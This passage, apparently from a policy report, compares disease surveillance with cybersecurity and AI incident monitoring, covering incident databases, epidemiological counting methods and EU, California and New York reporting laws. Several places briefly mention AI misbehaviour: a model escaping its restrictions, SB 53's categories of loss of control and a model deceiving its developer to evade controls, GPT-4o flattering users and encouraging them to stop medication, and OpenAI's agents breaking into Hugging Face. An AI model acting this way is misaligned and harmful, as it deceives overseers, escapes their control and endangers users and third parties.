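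By February 2011 Charney had dropped the most contentious part of his proposal, that internet providers should quarantine machines, because of concerns about privacy, safety and emergencies, according to Dark Reading (2011). He now favoured certificates that a computer could present to show it was healthy, an idea that *Fight computer viruses like epidemics* (2011) connects with the tactics used against SARS and H1N1 influenza. *Advancing the Idea of Collective Action to Improve Internet Security and Privacy* (Charney, 2011) gives the example of a bank that promotes better security on its customers' devices. This version needed no central authority, but it would protect other people less, because an infected computer that failed the bank's check could still attack them.

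Japan, Germany and Australia tried programs in which internet providers warned customers with infected computers and helped them clean up. These were milder than a general quarantine of infected computers, which no country adopted.

### The missing "CDC for cyber"

Several policy analysts have called for a "cyber CDC" or even a "cyber WHO". The EastWest Institute's *The Internet Health Model for Cybersecurity* recommended learning from public health, but noted that computers have no natural immune system and that human viruses do not attack on purpose. In January 2024, Google and the non-profit CyberGreen brought together 35 researchers to compare public health and cybersecurity. They agreed that "cyber public health" was a field of its own and that its first practical step should be to collect suitable data.

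Dykstra and Yurcik (2026), in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity*, explain why cybersecurity data are still so poor. Organisations define a data breach differently, so nobody knows how many happened last year. There is also no agreed denominator for calculating rates, because the population at risk could be people, accounts, devices, networks or companies. The choice can greatly change the measured rate. Suppose ten companies have 1,000 computers each, and an attacker infects 100 computers at one of them. The infection rate is 10 per cent of companies but only 1 per cent of computers. If the attacker instead infects ten computers at each company, the rate is 100 per cent of companies but still 1 per cent of computers.

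Dykstra and Yurcik blame economics more than technology. A company that improves its security also protects others, for example by forcing attackers to develop new methods, but it can't charge them for that protection. Companies therefore spend too little on security, and no company has much reason to pay for national statistics. Dykstra and Yurcik want the federal government to set definitions, collect reports and test which defences work.

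The paper makes a convincing economic argument but oversells public health as a model. It notes that Americans live more than 30 years longer than in 1900 and credits public health with 25 of those years. Clean water and vaccines must account for much of that gain, which better surveillance alone would not have produced. The paper also praises the American system for its rapid detection and coordinated response to COVID-19, which is hard to reconcile with what happened in February 2020. Its description of incident reporting as voluntary is too simple. Every American state requires companies to tell people when certain personal data have leaked, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that will require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The detailed rules for that law were still unfinished at the end of 2024.

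*Malware and Disease* explains that states report diseases to the CDC voluntarily. State laws require doctors and laboratories to report to the states, and the states cooperate with the CDC partly because it gives them money and expert help. People who call for a cyber CDC may also misunderstand this arrangement. Without similar state reporting laws, a federal computer-security agency would receive much less data.

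*Malware and Disease* attributes most of the difference between the two fields to American politics. Doctors and state governments resisted disease reporting too, but health officials won that argument around 1900, when they could appeal to the new science of bacteriology. CERT's founders worked in the 1980s, when far fewer people supported giving government new powers. Scherlis's point about trust is a reasonable defence of what they did, since companies would have been reluctant to tell a regulator about their own mistakes. It doesn't explain why the separate teams never agreed on definitions, which they could have done while keeping most of their independence.

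### Proposals for AI institutions, 2023–2024

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 led many people to ask what kind of international body should govern advanced AI. The most popular comparison was with nuclear energy. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General expressed support for the idea the following month.

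Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, divided the work among four possible institutions:

| Institution | Purpose | Main models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on what AI can do and how to manage it | The international panels on climate change, biodiversity and the ozone layer |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA and the bodies that oversee aviation and money laundering |
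| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out large-scale safety research | International physics laboratories such as CERN |

Health bodies were thus a model for distributing benefits, while the models for managing danger came from other fields. That choice makes sense if the aim is to stop companies from building or releasing an unsafe system. The IAEA can inspect a nuclear plant before anything goes wrong, while WHO mostly acts after people fall ill and needs a government's permission to enter the country. WHO is a more useful model for noticing harm that nobody predicted, but that was not the main concern of these proposals.

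In the same year Trager and colleagues published *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which took its models mainly from aviation, shipping and the rules against money laundering. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a government's AI regulations met an agreed standard and whether the government enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries specialised computer chips. International aviation is partly similar, because governments can keep out airlines from countries with poor safety oversight.

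This plan would have the penalties that the International Health Regulations lack. A government with weak rules would lose trade, which would give it a reason to improve them. But the same penalty could discourage governments from reporting accidents. A country that feared losing its certificate if it reported a serious AI incident would face much the same choice between reporting and protecting its trade as a nineteenth-century port with cholera. The certifying body would need to treat a prompt report as evidence of good oversight.

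*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews the many proposals for such bodies and sorts them into seven functions: scientific consensus, political consensus, policy coordination, enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the distribution of benefits. WHO does some of nearly all of these, though it has very little power to enforce. A call for "a WHO for AI" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which of these functions the new body would have.

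They might also want to avoid its weaknesses. At the workshop on Ebola that the National Academies summarised, experts discussed four rival designs, from a reformed WHO to a separate agency under the UN Secretary-General. Daniel López-Acuña, a former WHO adviser, called the existing system for infectious disease "good for alert, but weak for response". A new agency might not fix that, he thought, since it would still have to work with all the bodies that already respond to emergencies. (Plans for responding to AI emergencies came later.)

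In September 2024, an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI and a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training, but did not recommend a new agency at that stage.

### What AI could borrow from HIV

The Global Fund, which Ho and colleagues used as a model, began work in 2002. Governments, companies and foundations pay into it, and countries apply for money to spend on prevention and treatment. People affected by AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria have a vote on its board, as do charities and governments. A similar fund for AI could pay for a poor country's incident-reporting office as well as its access to AI. This would avoid a weakness of the International Health Regulations, which provide no money for surveillance.

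The comparison is weaker for access to AI models themselves. HIV drugs help the patient and make transmission less likely, so treating more people also protects those without HIV. Giving more people a powerful AI model could bring large benefits, but some of them might use it to attack others.

Campaigners also fought over the price of HIV drugs. In 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350, and later that year members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could override patents to protect public health. By analogy, a government could require an AI company to license an important safety technique to its competitors. This seems easier to justify than forcing the company to hand over the model, because competitors' use of the technique would make the public safer.

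Patient activism is harder to transfer to AI. Members of ACT UP shared a diagnosis, met one another at clinics and knew what they wanted from the government. A person wrongly refused a loan may never learn that AI was involved, let alone find others in the same position. The three papers of 2023 don't take patient movements as a model, which is unsurprising because they concern international institutions. But the omission matters, because activists got women's illnesses into the American definition of AIDS.

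*Malware and Disease* also applies a warning from HIV reporting to computer security. Opponents of reporting HIV cases by name feared that others would use the information to harm the people it was meant to help. A company that reports a security failure may likewise worry that it will be sued, or that attackers will learn of the flaw before it is fixed.

### A common enemy or a prized asset

Critics of the public-health model can raise the more basic objection that companies and governments want advanced AI, while nobody wants cholera. A country that reports an outbreak loses some trade and perhaps some prestige, but it and its neighbours all want the disease gone. An AI model may be worth billions of dollars to its owner, and rival governments expect such models to add to their military power. Withdrawing a dangerous model is the obvious response, but it destroys some of that value and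 may let a competitor get ahead.

AI incident reports are also more sensitive than disease reports. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, laboratories everywhere could develop tests. From a detailed account of how an AI system escaped its restrictions, a rival might learn how capable the system was and a criminal might learn how to repeat the escape. Outsiders also cannot easily check what a company reports. SARS reached Hong Kong regardless of what officials in Guangdong said, but outsiders may never learn of a dangerous result in a company's private test.

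Disease reporting also had to overcome commercial and national interests. Britain opposed sanitary rules for decades to protect its shipping, and governments have hidden outbreaks to protect trade. States have also valued diseases as weapons. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed that WHO eradicate smallpox, and it donated large amounts of vaccine to the campaign. The campaign succeeded even though the Soviet Union was secretly working on smallpox as a weapon.

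Computer security falls somewhere between the two, because spies value software flaws. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years to break into foreign computers. In May 2017, criminals or spies used the agency's stolen tool in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, with a public identification number for the flaw, but many organisations had not installed it. A warning system can evidently be useful even when some of the governments and companies that run it keep secrets from it, although those secrets may do great harm.

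The history of disease reporting therefore shows that states with competing interests can cooperate. It gives less reason to expect cooperation over the asset they are competing for, since the Soviet Union could help vaccinate people abroad without having to give up its weapons programme. Rival states will probably agree to report harm that has already crossed a border well before they agree to share what happens inside their laboratories.

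Companies may also want something in return for reporting incidents. Around 1900 many American doctors regarded tuberculosis reporting as unpaid work and a threat to their authority. Health officials won them over by promising not to interfere with their treatment of private patients. An AI regulator could make a similar promise, for example to keep technical details confidential and not to use a prompt report as grounds for a fine. Such a promise limits what officials can do with what they learn. *Malware and Disease* argues that the bargain with the doctors still restricts American health departments.

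## Counting AI incidents with the methods of epidemiology

By 2024 several organisations were collecting reports of AI incidents, but they had no reliable way to tell whether AI was becoming more dangerous or just more common. Epidemiologists have long worked with data that is late, incomplete and distorted by publicity, and some AI researchers have tried their methods.

### What the databases collect

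The AI Incident Database (AIID) is public, and anyone can submit a report to it. In October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports of them. Its editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers AI news from around the world. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly have done so a "hazard". If a self-driving car stops just short of a cyclist, the AIID's editors can count it as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard.

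Editors also have to decide when two events count as the same incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that the AIID classes events as "variants" if their causes and harms are similar to those of an incident already on file. If a thousand people lose money to the same voice-cloning scam, the total could therefore rise by one or by a thousand. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that the definition of an incident now also affects companies' legal obligations.

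Most entries in both collections come from the press. Few companies have had to report incidents (the laws changing this came later), and people harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. Journalists prefer stories that are new or involve a famous company, so they cover the first wrongful arrest based on facial recognition but may not cover the fiftieth. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that one AIID entry concerns New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The entry records what the police did with the software but not how often the software was wrong.

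*A pragmatic classification framework* argues that, because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. A lower bound is useful for showing that a problem exists, but it doesn't help much with trends, because the unreported share can change from year to year.

### Why a count can double

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often a use causes harm, and how much of the harm gets reported. In this invented example, the count doubles in the second year for four different reasons:

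| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1% | 10 |
| Second year, more harm per use | 10 million | 200 | 1% | 20 |
| Second year, more use | 20 million | 100 | 1% | 20 |
| Second year, more attention | 10 million | 100 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year, safer but busier and better known | 20 million | 50 | 2% | 20 |

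In the last row, the system has become twice as safe, yet a newspaper could truthfully report that incidents have doubled. A regulator who sees only the final column cannot tell whether to recall the product.

### Six phases and three corrections

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations. Their team includes Sean McGregor, who created the AIID. They place each type of incident in one of six phases instead of calculating an exact risk, as health agencies did with COVID-19 when case counts were unreliable. A harm is in the *endemic* phase if it continues at a fairly steady level.

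| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them fewer and less severe |
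| Rare and mitigated | Controls work and incidents are infrequent and minor |

A type of incident can also move back to an earlier phase, for example when criminals find a way around a safeguard. The phases are meant to guide spending. Regulators might only monitor a rare harm, but send investigators when a harm is growing rapidly.

Abraham and colleagues correct the counts before assigning a phase. One correction adjusts for reporting delay. If only half of incidents usually reach the database within a month, and editors have recorded 10 for last month, the best estimate is 20. Epidemiologists call this *nowcasting*. Another correction divides incidents by a measure of exposure, such as miles driven.

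The third adjustment is for media attention. Abraham and colleagues use Google searches for the word "deepfake" to estimate how many reports publicity would produce, then examine the reports beyond that number. This could also remove reports of real harm, because a wave of deepfake fraud would itself make people search for the word. A rise of one standard deviation in searches went with 88 per cent more incidents, but the link was not statistically significant.

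### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to check press reports against official records. California requires companies that test these cars on its public roads to report every collision to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year.

The AI Incident Database recorded 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, covered in 565 reports. The mean reporting delay was 170 days. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for much of the mean.

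They sorted each month into a phase twice, once from the AIID and once from the DMV's collision reports. The two results matched in 15.3 per cent of months, or 13 out of 85. Some matches would happen by luck, so they used *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each source assigns each phase. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Adjusting for chance matters because two weather forecasters who each predict rain at random on 10 per cent of days will still agree on 82 per cent of days, mostly because both usually say "dry". For the cars, chance would produce 9.7 per cent agreement, so κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, which means the AIID and the DMV agreed on the phase only slightly more often than expected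 by chance.

This is a damaging result for the AIID, and more credible because the database's own creator helped to publish it. But the comparison was harsh. The AIID had no incidents at all in 46 of the 85 months, while the DMV had at least one collision in every month, so the two could never have agreed in more than 39. They also cover different events. The DMV's reports include minor bumps, and the AIID's incidents come from outside California too. Nor are the DMV phases a perfect standard, because they come from the number of collisions and not from collisions per mile. (The paper's figures need checking as well. It gives the period as January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.)

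Anyone relying on the AIID would have missed that the company Cruise suspended its robotaxi operations in October 2023, after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. In the DMV data, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the AIID, the average risk score for self-driving cars was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Press coverage may explain the rise, though it was small enough to be chance.

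Dividing incidents by miles driven gives a better idea of risk. The AIID lists 39 incidents between December 2020 and November 2024. Companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California during that period, so the rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues think this suggests that growing traffic, rather than worse driving, produced the incidents. They may be right, but the fall was not statistically significant, and some of the incidents happened outside California.

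The phase labels are fragile. The classification compares each month with the average for the whole period, about 0.6 incidents a month, so a month with a single incident counts as above normal. As a result, the "rare" phases never appear, even though incidents were rare. A small change to one threshold moves 26 months, a fifth of the total, from "endemic and mitigated" to "endemic and unmitigated".

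### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. No agency counts them, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. They looked for *change points*, dates when the average of a series shifts.

Abraham and colleagues used a program that detected two changes, and they consider only the second important for policy. In that second change, in March 2022, the adjusted risk rose above its earlier level, and it stayed higher on average for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so the corrections seem to have revealed the change a year sooner than the raw count did.

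The exact date is very uncertain. Abraham and colleagues link it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they attribute a surge in 2023 to Roop. When they varied their assumptions about exposure, the change point moved to February 2022 or September 2021. In a finer breakdown of the same data, the adjusted risk does not rise clearly above its long-run average until January 2023. The evidence supports a lasting rise that began between late 2021 and early 2023.

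Much of the uncertainty comes from the denominator, the number of deepfake tools in circulation. Abraham and colleagues approximated it using stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and users can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. They added up the stars of eight deepfake projects and halved the value of each star every two years, since old tools fall out of use.

A GitHub star is a poor measure of use. A programmer may star a project without ever running it, and a criminal may make thousands of fakes without a GitHub account or use a commercial service that isn't on GitHub. If publicity triples the number of stars while the number of fakes and the harm from them double, harm per star falls by a third even though harm per fake hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in 2025. From February to September the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month,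 the most in any period, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether deepfakes had become less risky or stars had simply grown faster than incidents.

The weak data also undermine their conclusions about policy. They tested 22 laws, platform rules and other measures, and found that risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. They infer that platforms can reduce the harm where international declarations can't. That is plausible, but one or two incidents could have produced the whole effect. The test compared the three months before the change with the three months after, and the AIID was recording only about one deepfake incident every three months at the time.

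### Would a panel of experts do better?

Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts, rather than software, should assign the phases. The panels would use the corrected counts and what they know about the technology and who is using it.

The researchers had already overruled their own model once. Its six-phase rules classified deepfakes after March 2022 as "endemic and mitigated" because the adjusted risk was drifting slightly downwards. The researchers chose "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had produced a lasting reduction. This was sensible, and a panel could make this sort of correction.

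For self-driving cars, they tried to show that a well-informed person could find the important changes using the AIID alone. They left out Tesla's cars, which had human supervisors, and read the remaining reports for signs of where companies were operating. Three events stood out: Waymo's first recorded incident in California in February 2016, Cruise's first appearance in the database in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. They say the last two match important shifts in the DMV data.

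This is weak evidence for panels. Abraham and colleagues did the reading themselves instead of convening a panel, and they did it after analysing the DMV data, so they knew roughly what they were looking for. The nearest shifts in that data came in December 2021, six months before the first event they chose, and August 2023, two months before the second. They also concede that they had identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

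In a fairer test, several experts who have not seen the DMV data would each use the AIID reports to date the changes independently. The researchers would then compare the experts' dates with one another and with the official record. They would need to interpret the results cautiously, because the three experts who agreed fairly well in the earlier test of WHO's reporting rules were judging past outbreaks with the benefit of hindsight.

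News coverage can also influence expert panels. In early 2026, a post on the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues use this example to show how much the public wants such judgements and how carefully experts should make them. It also suggests how a panel could mislead itself. If a panel declares that voice-cloning scams are expanding rapidly, reporters may look for more victims, and their articles may enter the AIID. At its next meeting, the panel would then find a higher count that seems to confirm its decision.

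Written criteria and asking members to record their judgements separately before discussing them would both help. But neither can replace a source of information that doesn't depend on the press, such as the DMV's records, without which nobody would have known how badly the AIID had done.

### Reports from users

Drug and vaccine regulators collect reports directly from patients, doctors and manufacturers. In the United States, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). A single report is weak evidence that a vaccine caused an illness, because some people would have fallen ill anyway, so analysts look for illnesses that are reported unusually often. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites VAERS as a precedent and recommends that AI developers and users be able to report harm in a similar way.

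Dai and colleagues write that such a system would need people to report their experiences with one AI product, someone to combine the reports over time, and a pattern agreed in advance that leads to action. They contrast VAERS with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the bank concerned. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no law or enforcement action that has come from the complaints as a whole.

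Social media already provides a poor form of surveillance for AI incidents. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users posted examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Word of the fault spread easily because it affected nearly everyone and many of the examples were funny. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but led to no comparable action, partly because the problem was harder to fix.

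*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) examines a large Reddit forum and finds that posts about therapy and personal attachment to ChatGPT began to increase faster on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues say that an analyst could have spotted this change almost as it happened. An incident database is likely to miss emotional dependence on a chatbot, because the dependence is ongoing and gives journalists no single event to cover. But forum posts can't show how many users are affected, since people who post about ChatGPT are not typical of its users.

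A related paper offers a way to find patterns in reports without knowing how many cases go unreported. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone exposed. Suppose young men are 10 per cent of the people who received a vaccine but 30 per cent of those reporting a heart problem. They are over-represented by a factor of three:

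over-representation = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its members' chance of suffering the harm divided by the average person's chance. Its relative reporting is the number of reports it files per case of harm divided by the average number per case. If young men file three times as many reports per person as average, but at most 1.5 times as many per case, their risk must be at least 3 ÷ 1.5, or twice the average.

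Analysts want to repeat this check whenever a report arrives, but checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. Dai and colleagues therefore use *sequential tests*, which require enough evidence to keep the chance of any false alarm below a set limit, here 10 per cent, however often analysts check.

They tried three such tests on real VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With the alarm set at twice the expected share, the tests singled out men aged 18 to 29 after only 34 to 69 reports, a count reached between 22 February and 28 March 2021. However, the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, whereas in early 2021 somebody would first have had to suspect it.

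The method would suit a bank's loan software, because the bank knows who applied. It would be harder to use for a chatbot whose operator doesn't know users' ages or health. Because it compares groups, it could also easily miss a fault that harmed everyone equally, as the GPT-4o update nearly did.

Somebody must also run the reporting system. A company can withdraw a faulty model but may prefer to keep the reports quiet, while an outside group can publish them but can't fix the product and may run out of money. Hospitals that buy AI tools are a useful middle option because they see the errors and can put pressure on the supplier. Any of them would have to deal with organised false reports and with users who don't know they can report problems.

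### Sentinel testing

User reports leave out people who don't realise they have been harmed. Sentinel surveillance avoided this problem for HIV. The equivalent for AI would be to regularly check a sample of a system's real work, including cases nobody complained about.

In *Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure*, a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Lipskiy and Flowerday (2026) suggest using selected hospitals as sentinel sites. Routine performance figures would serve as indicator-based surveillance, and doctors' concerns and suppliers' notices as event-based surveillance. The sentinel hospitals would add detailed reviews of individual cases. They point to a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that the program missed many patients and raised many false alarms. Each hospital might have blamed its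 own staff or patients for these errors, but comparing several hospitals would make it easier to see that the program was at fault.

Suppose ten hospitals use the same AI program to write up doctors' appointments. Each month, reviewers at every hospital check 200 randomly chosen notes against recordings of the appointments. If they find serious errors in 20 of the 2,000 notes, the error rate is 1 per cent. If they find errors that serious in 40 notes the month after an update, the rate has doubled, and the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The denominator is known, and press coverage does not affect the result.

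This would require several things that most AI users don't have. The hospitals would need the same written definition of a serious error, and reviewers who didn't know which version of the program had written a note. The supplier would have to tell the hospitals when it changed the program. Patients would have to agree to be recorded, and someone would have to pay for the reviewers' time. The hospitals should include some small and poorly staffed ones, because an error that a large teaching hospital catches may reach the patient elsewhere.

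For a general chatbot, the best sample would come from the company's own records. Anthropic already has a tool, Clio, that groups conversations with its Claude models by topic. Dai and colleagues describe it as a way to discover unexpected uses. An outside body could ask for a random sample of conversations every month, with names removed, and have reviewers look for signs of delusion or dependence. Volunteers who shared their conversations would be easier to recruit, but they would probably differ from other users and might change their behavior because they knew someone was reading.

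Sampling works only for fairly common harms. If one conversation in 100,000 contributes to a suicide, a monthly sample of 2,000 would include such a case about once every four years, and reviewers might not recognise it from the conversation alone. Reports from families and doctors would be far more likely to reveal it. Removing names also means that a reviewer who found a user in danger could not contact them, a problem the antenatal HIV surveys also faced.

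## Rules for reporting and escalating AI incidents, 2024–2026

Before 2025, hardly any company was legally required to tell a government when its general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, caused harm. By July 2025, only China and the European Union had imposed such a requirement, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's requirement took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Companies know far more about their own failures than journalists do, so these laws could fill some gaps in the incident databases. But most of the legal definitions of an incident cover only events that have already hurt someone.

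### The European Union's two duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Both use the term *serious incident*, an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
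- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official copy of the current text, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to report an incident to the product-safety regulator in the country where it happened. The company must report as soon as it finds that the system probably caused the harm, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries. The company can send an incomplete report first. During its investigation, it must tell the regulator before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The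 regulator must notify the Commission immediately and act within seven days.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) describes notification as a two-stage procedure and says that people will probably not all apply the threshold for a serious incident in the same way. Disease reports also move in two stages, from a clinic to a ministry and then to WHO, and many are lost at the first stage.

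Article 73 formally applied from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier a law called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to 2028 for some of them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its date did not change. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a regulator would probably struggle to punish a company for not reporting.

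Even after 2027, many deaths will not have to be reported under Article 73. If a medical device contains AI, its maker reports injuries under the rules for medical devices and only infringements of fundamental rights under the AI Act. Two regulators could therefore each learn of only part of the harm from the same faulty model.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly those powerful enough to affect the whole EU market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Commission gained the power to enforce this requirement in August 2026.

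The article doesn't specify how many days count as undue delay, but a voluntary code of practice does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the limits as two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The company reporting the incident then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

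Companies that sign the code must also track near misses. They don't have to report them, but must consider them when reassessing their safety measures, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The code's suggested monitoring methods include watching public forums and social media, which is event-based surveillance of a company's own product.

It remains unclear how serious an incident must be to require reporting. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many terms in the definition vague or undefined, and companies have widely complained about this. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but Freshfields, another law firm, notes that it covers only Article 73. The guidance therefore did not help the companies with the most powerful models. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in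 July 2026, OpenAI notified the Commission, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed nothing formal about another security incident that the AI Office knew about.

### California, New York and the OECD

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to the developers of the largest models. They must report a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

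1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's *weights*, and this leads to death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.
2. A *catastrophic risk* comes true and does harm. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
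3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the legal text at Counsel Stack. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. CalMatters (2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation and that the law protects employees who raise concerns. Members of the public can also report incidents. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the Office will publish only an anonymised summary each year,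 according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The OECD has published a common reporting framework, a voluntary list of 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, such as who suffered harm and what the system was supposed to do. It sets no deadline for reporting. Like WHO's standard disease names, it is meant to make counts from different countries comparable. The European Commission wants its own reporting to match the framework.

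The table compares these rules with the International Health Regulations (IHR) of 2005.

| | Trigger | Deadline | Unofficial reports | Verification | Sharing between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHR (2005) | One of four listed diseases, or "yes" to two of four questions | 24 hours after assessment | WHO can use any source | WHO asks the government, which has 24 hours to reply | WHO can warn other states in certain cases |
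| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days after learning of it | Anyone can complain to the national regulator | The company investigates, and the regulator acts within 7 days | The regulator notifies the Commission |
| EU, Article 55 and code | Serious incident with a powerful general-purpose model | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days in the code | A panel of scientists can alert the AI Office | The AI Office can demand documents and test the model | No duty to tell states outside the EU |
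| California (New York is similar) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; New York 72 hours | The public can report | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports | No duty to tell other countries |
| OECD framework | None | None | Anyone can use the format | None | Makes reports easier to compare |

The European rules provide stronger enforcement powers than the health rules. The AI Office can test a company's model and fine the company, while WHO can't enter a country without permission or fine anyone.

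The AI rules are weaker than the health rules at catching unexpected harm. Under the health rules, a serious event of unknown cause is reportable because it is unusual, and a chemical leak can be reportable before anyone falls ill. No AI law has a similar test for unusual events. A developer that notices its model behaving strangely in thousands of conversations, without any known harm, generally does not have to report it.

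The reporting period also begins only when the company learns of the incident, so a company that is slow to recognise a problem does not miss the deadline. The International Health Regulations of 1969 worked the same way.

The largest gap in these rules is in reporting between countries. An EU regulator must inform the Commission, but California has no duty to warn Japan or France if it learns that someone has stolen a model's weights.

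### Eight criteria for an international response

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a set of rules for deciding when an AI incident should concern other countries. Their eight criteria work as an escalation trigger, like Annex 2 of the health rules. An official goes through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
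3. Does the incident meet one of the conditions for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents? If so, the official assesses them together.
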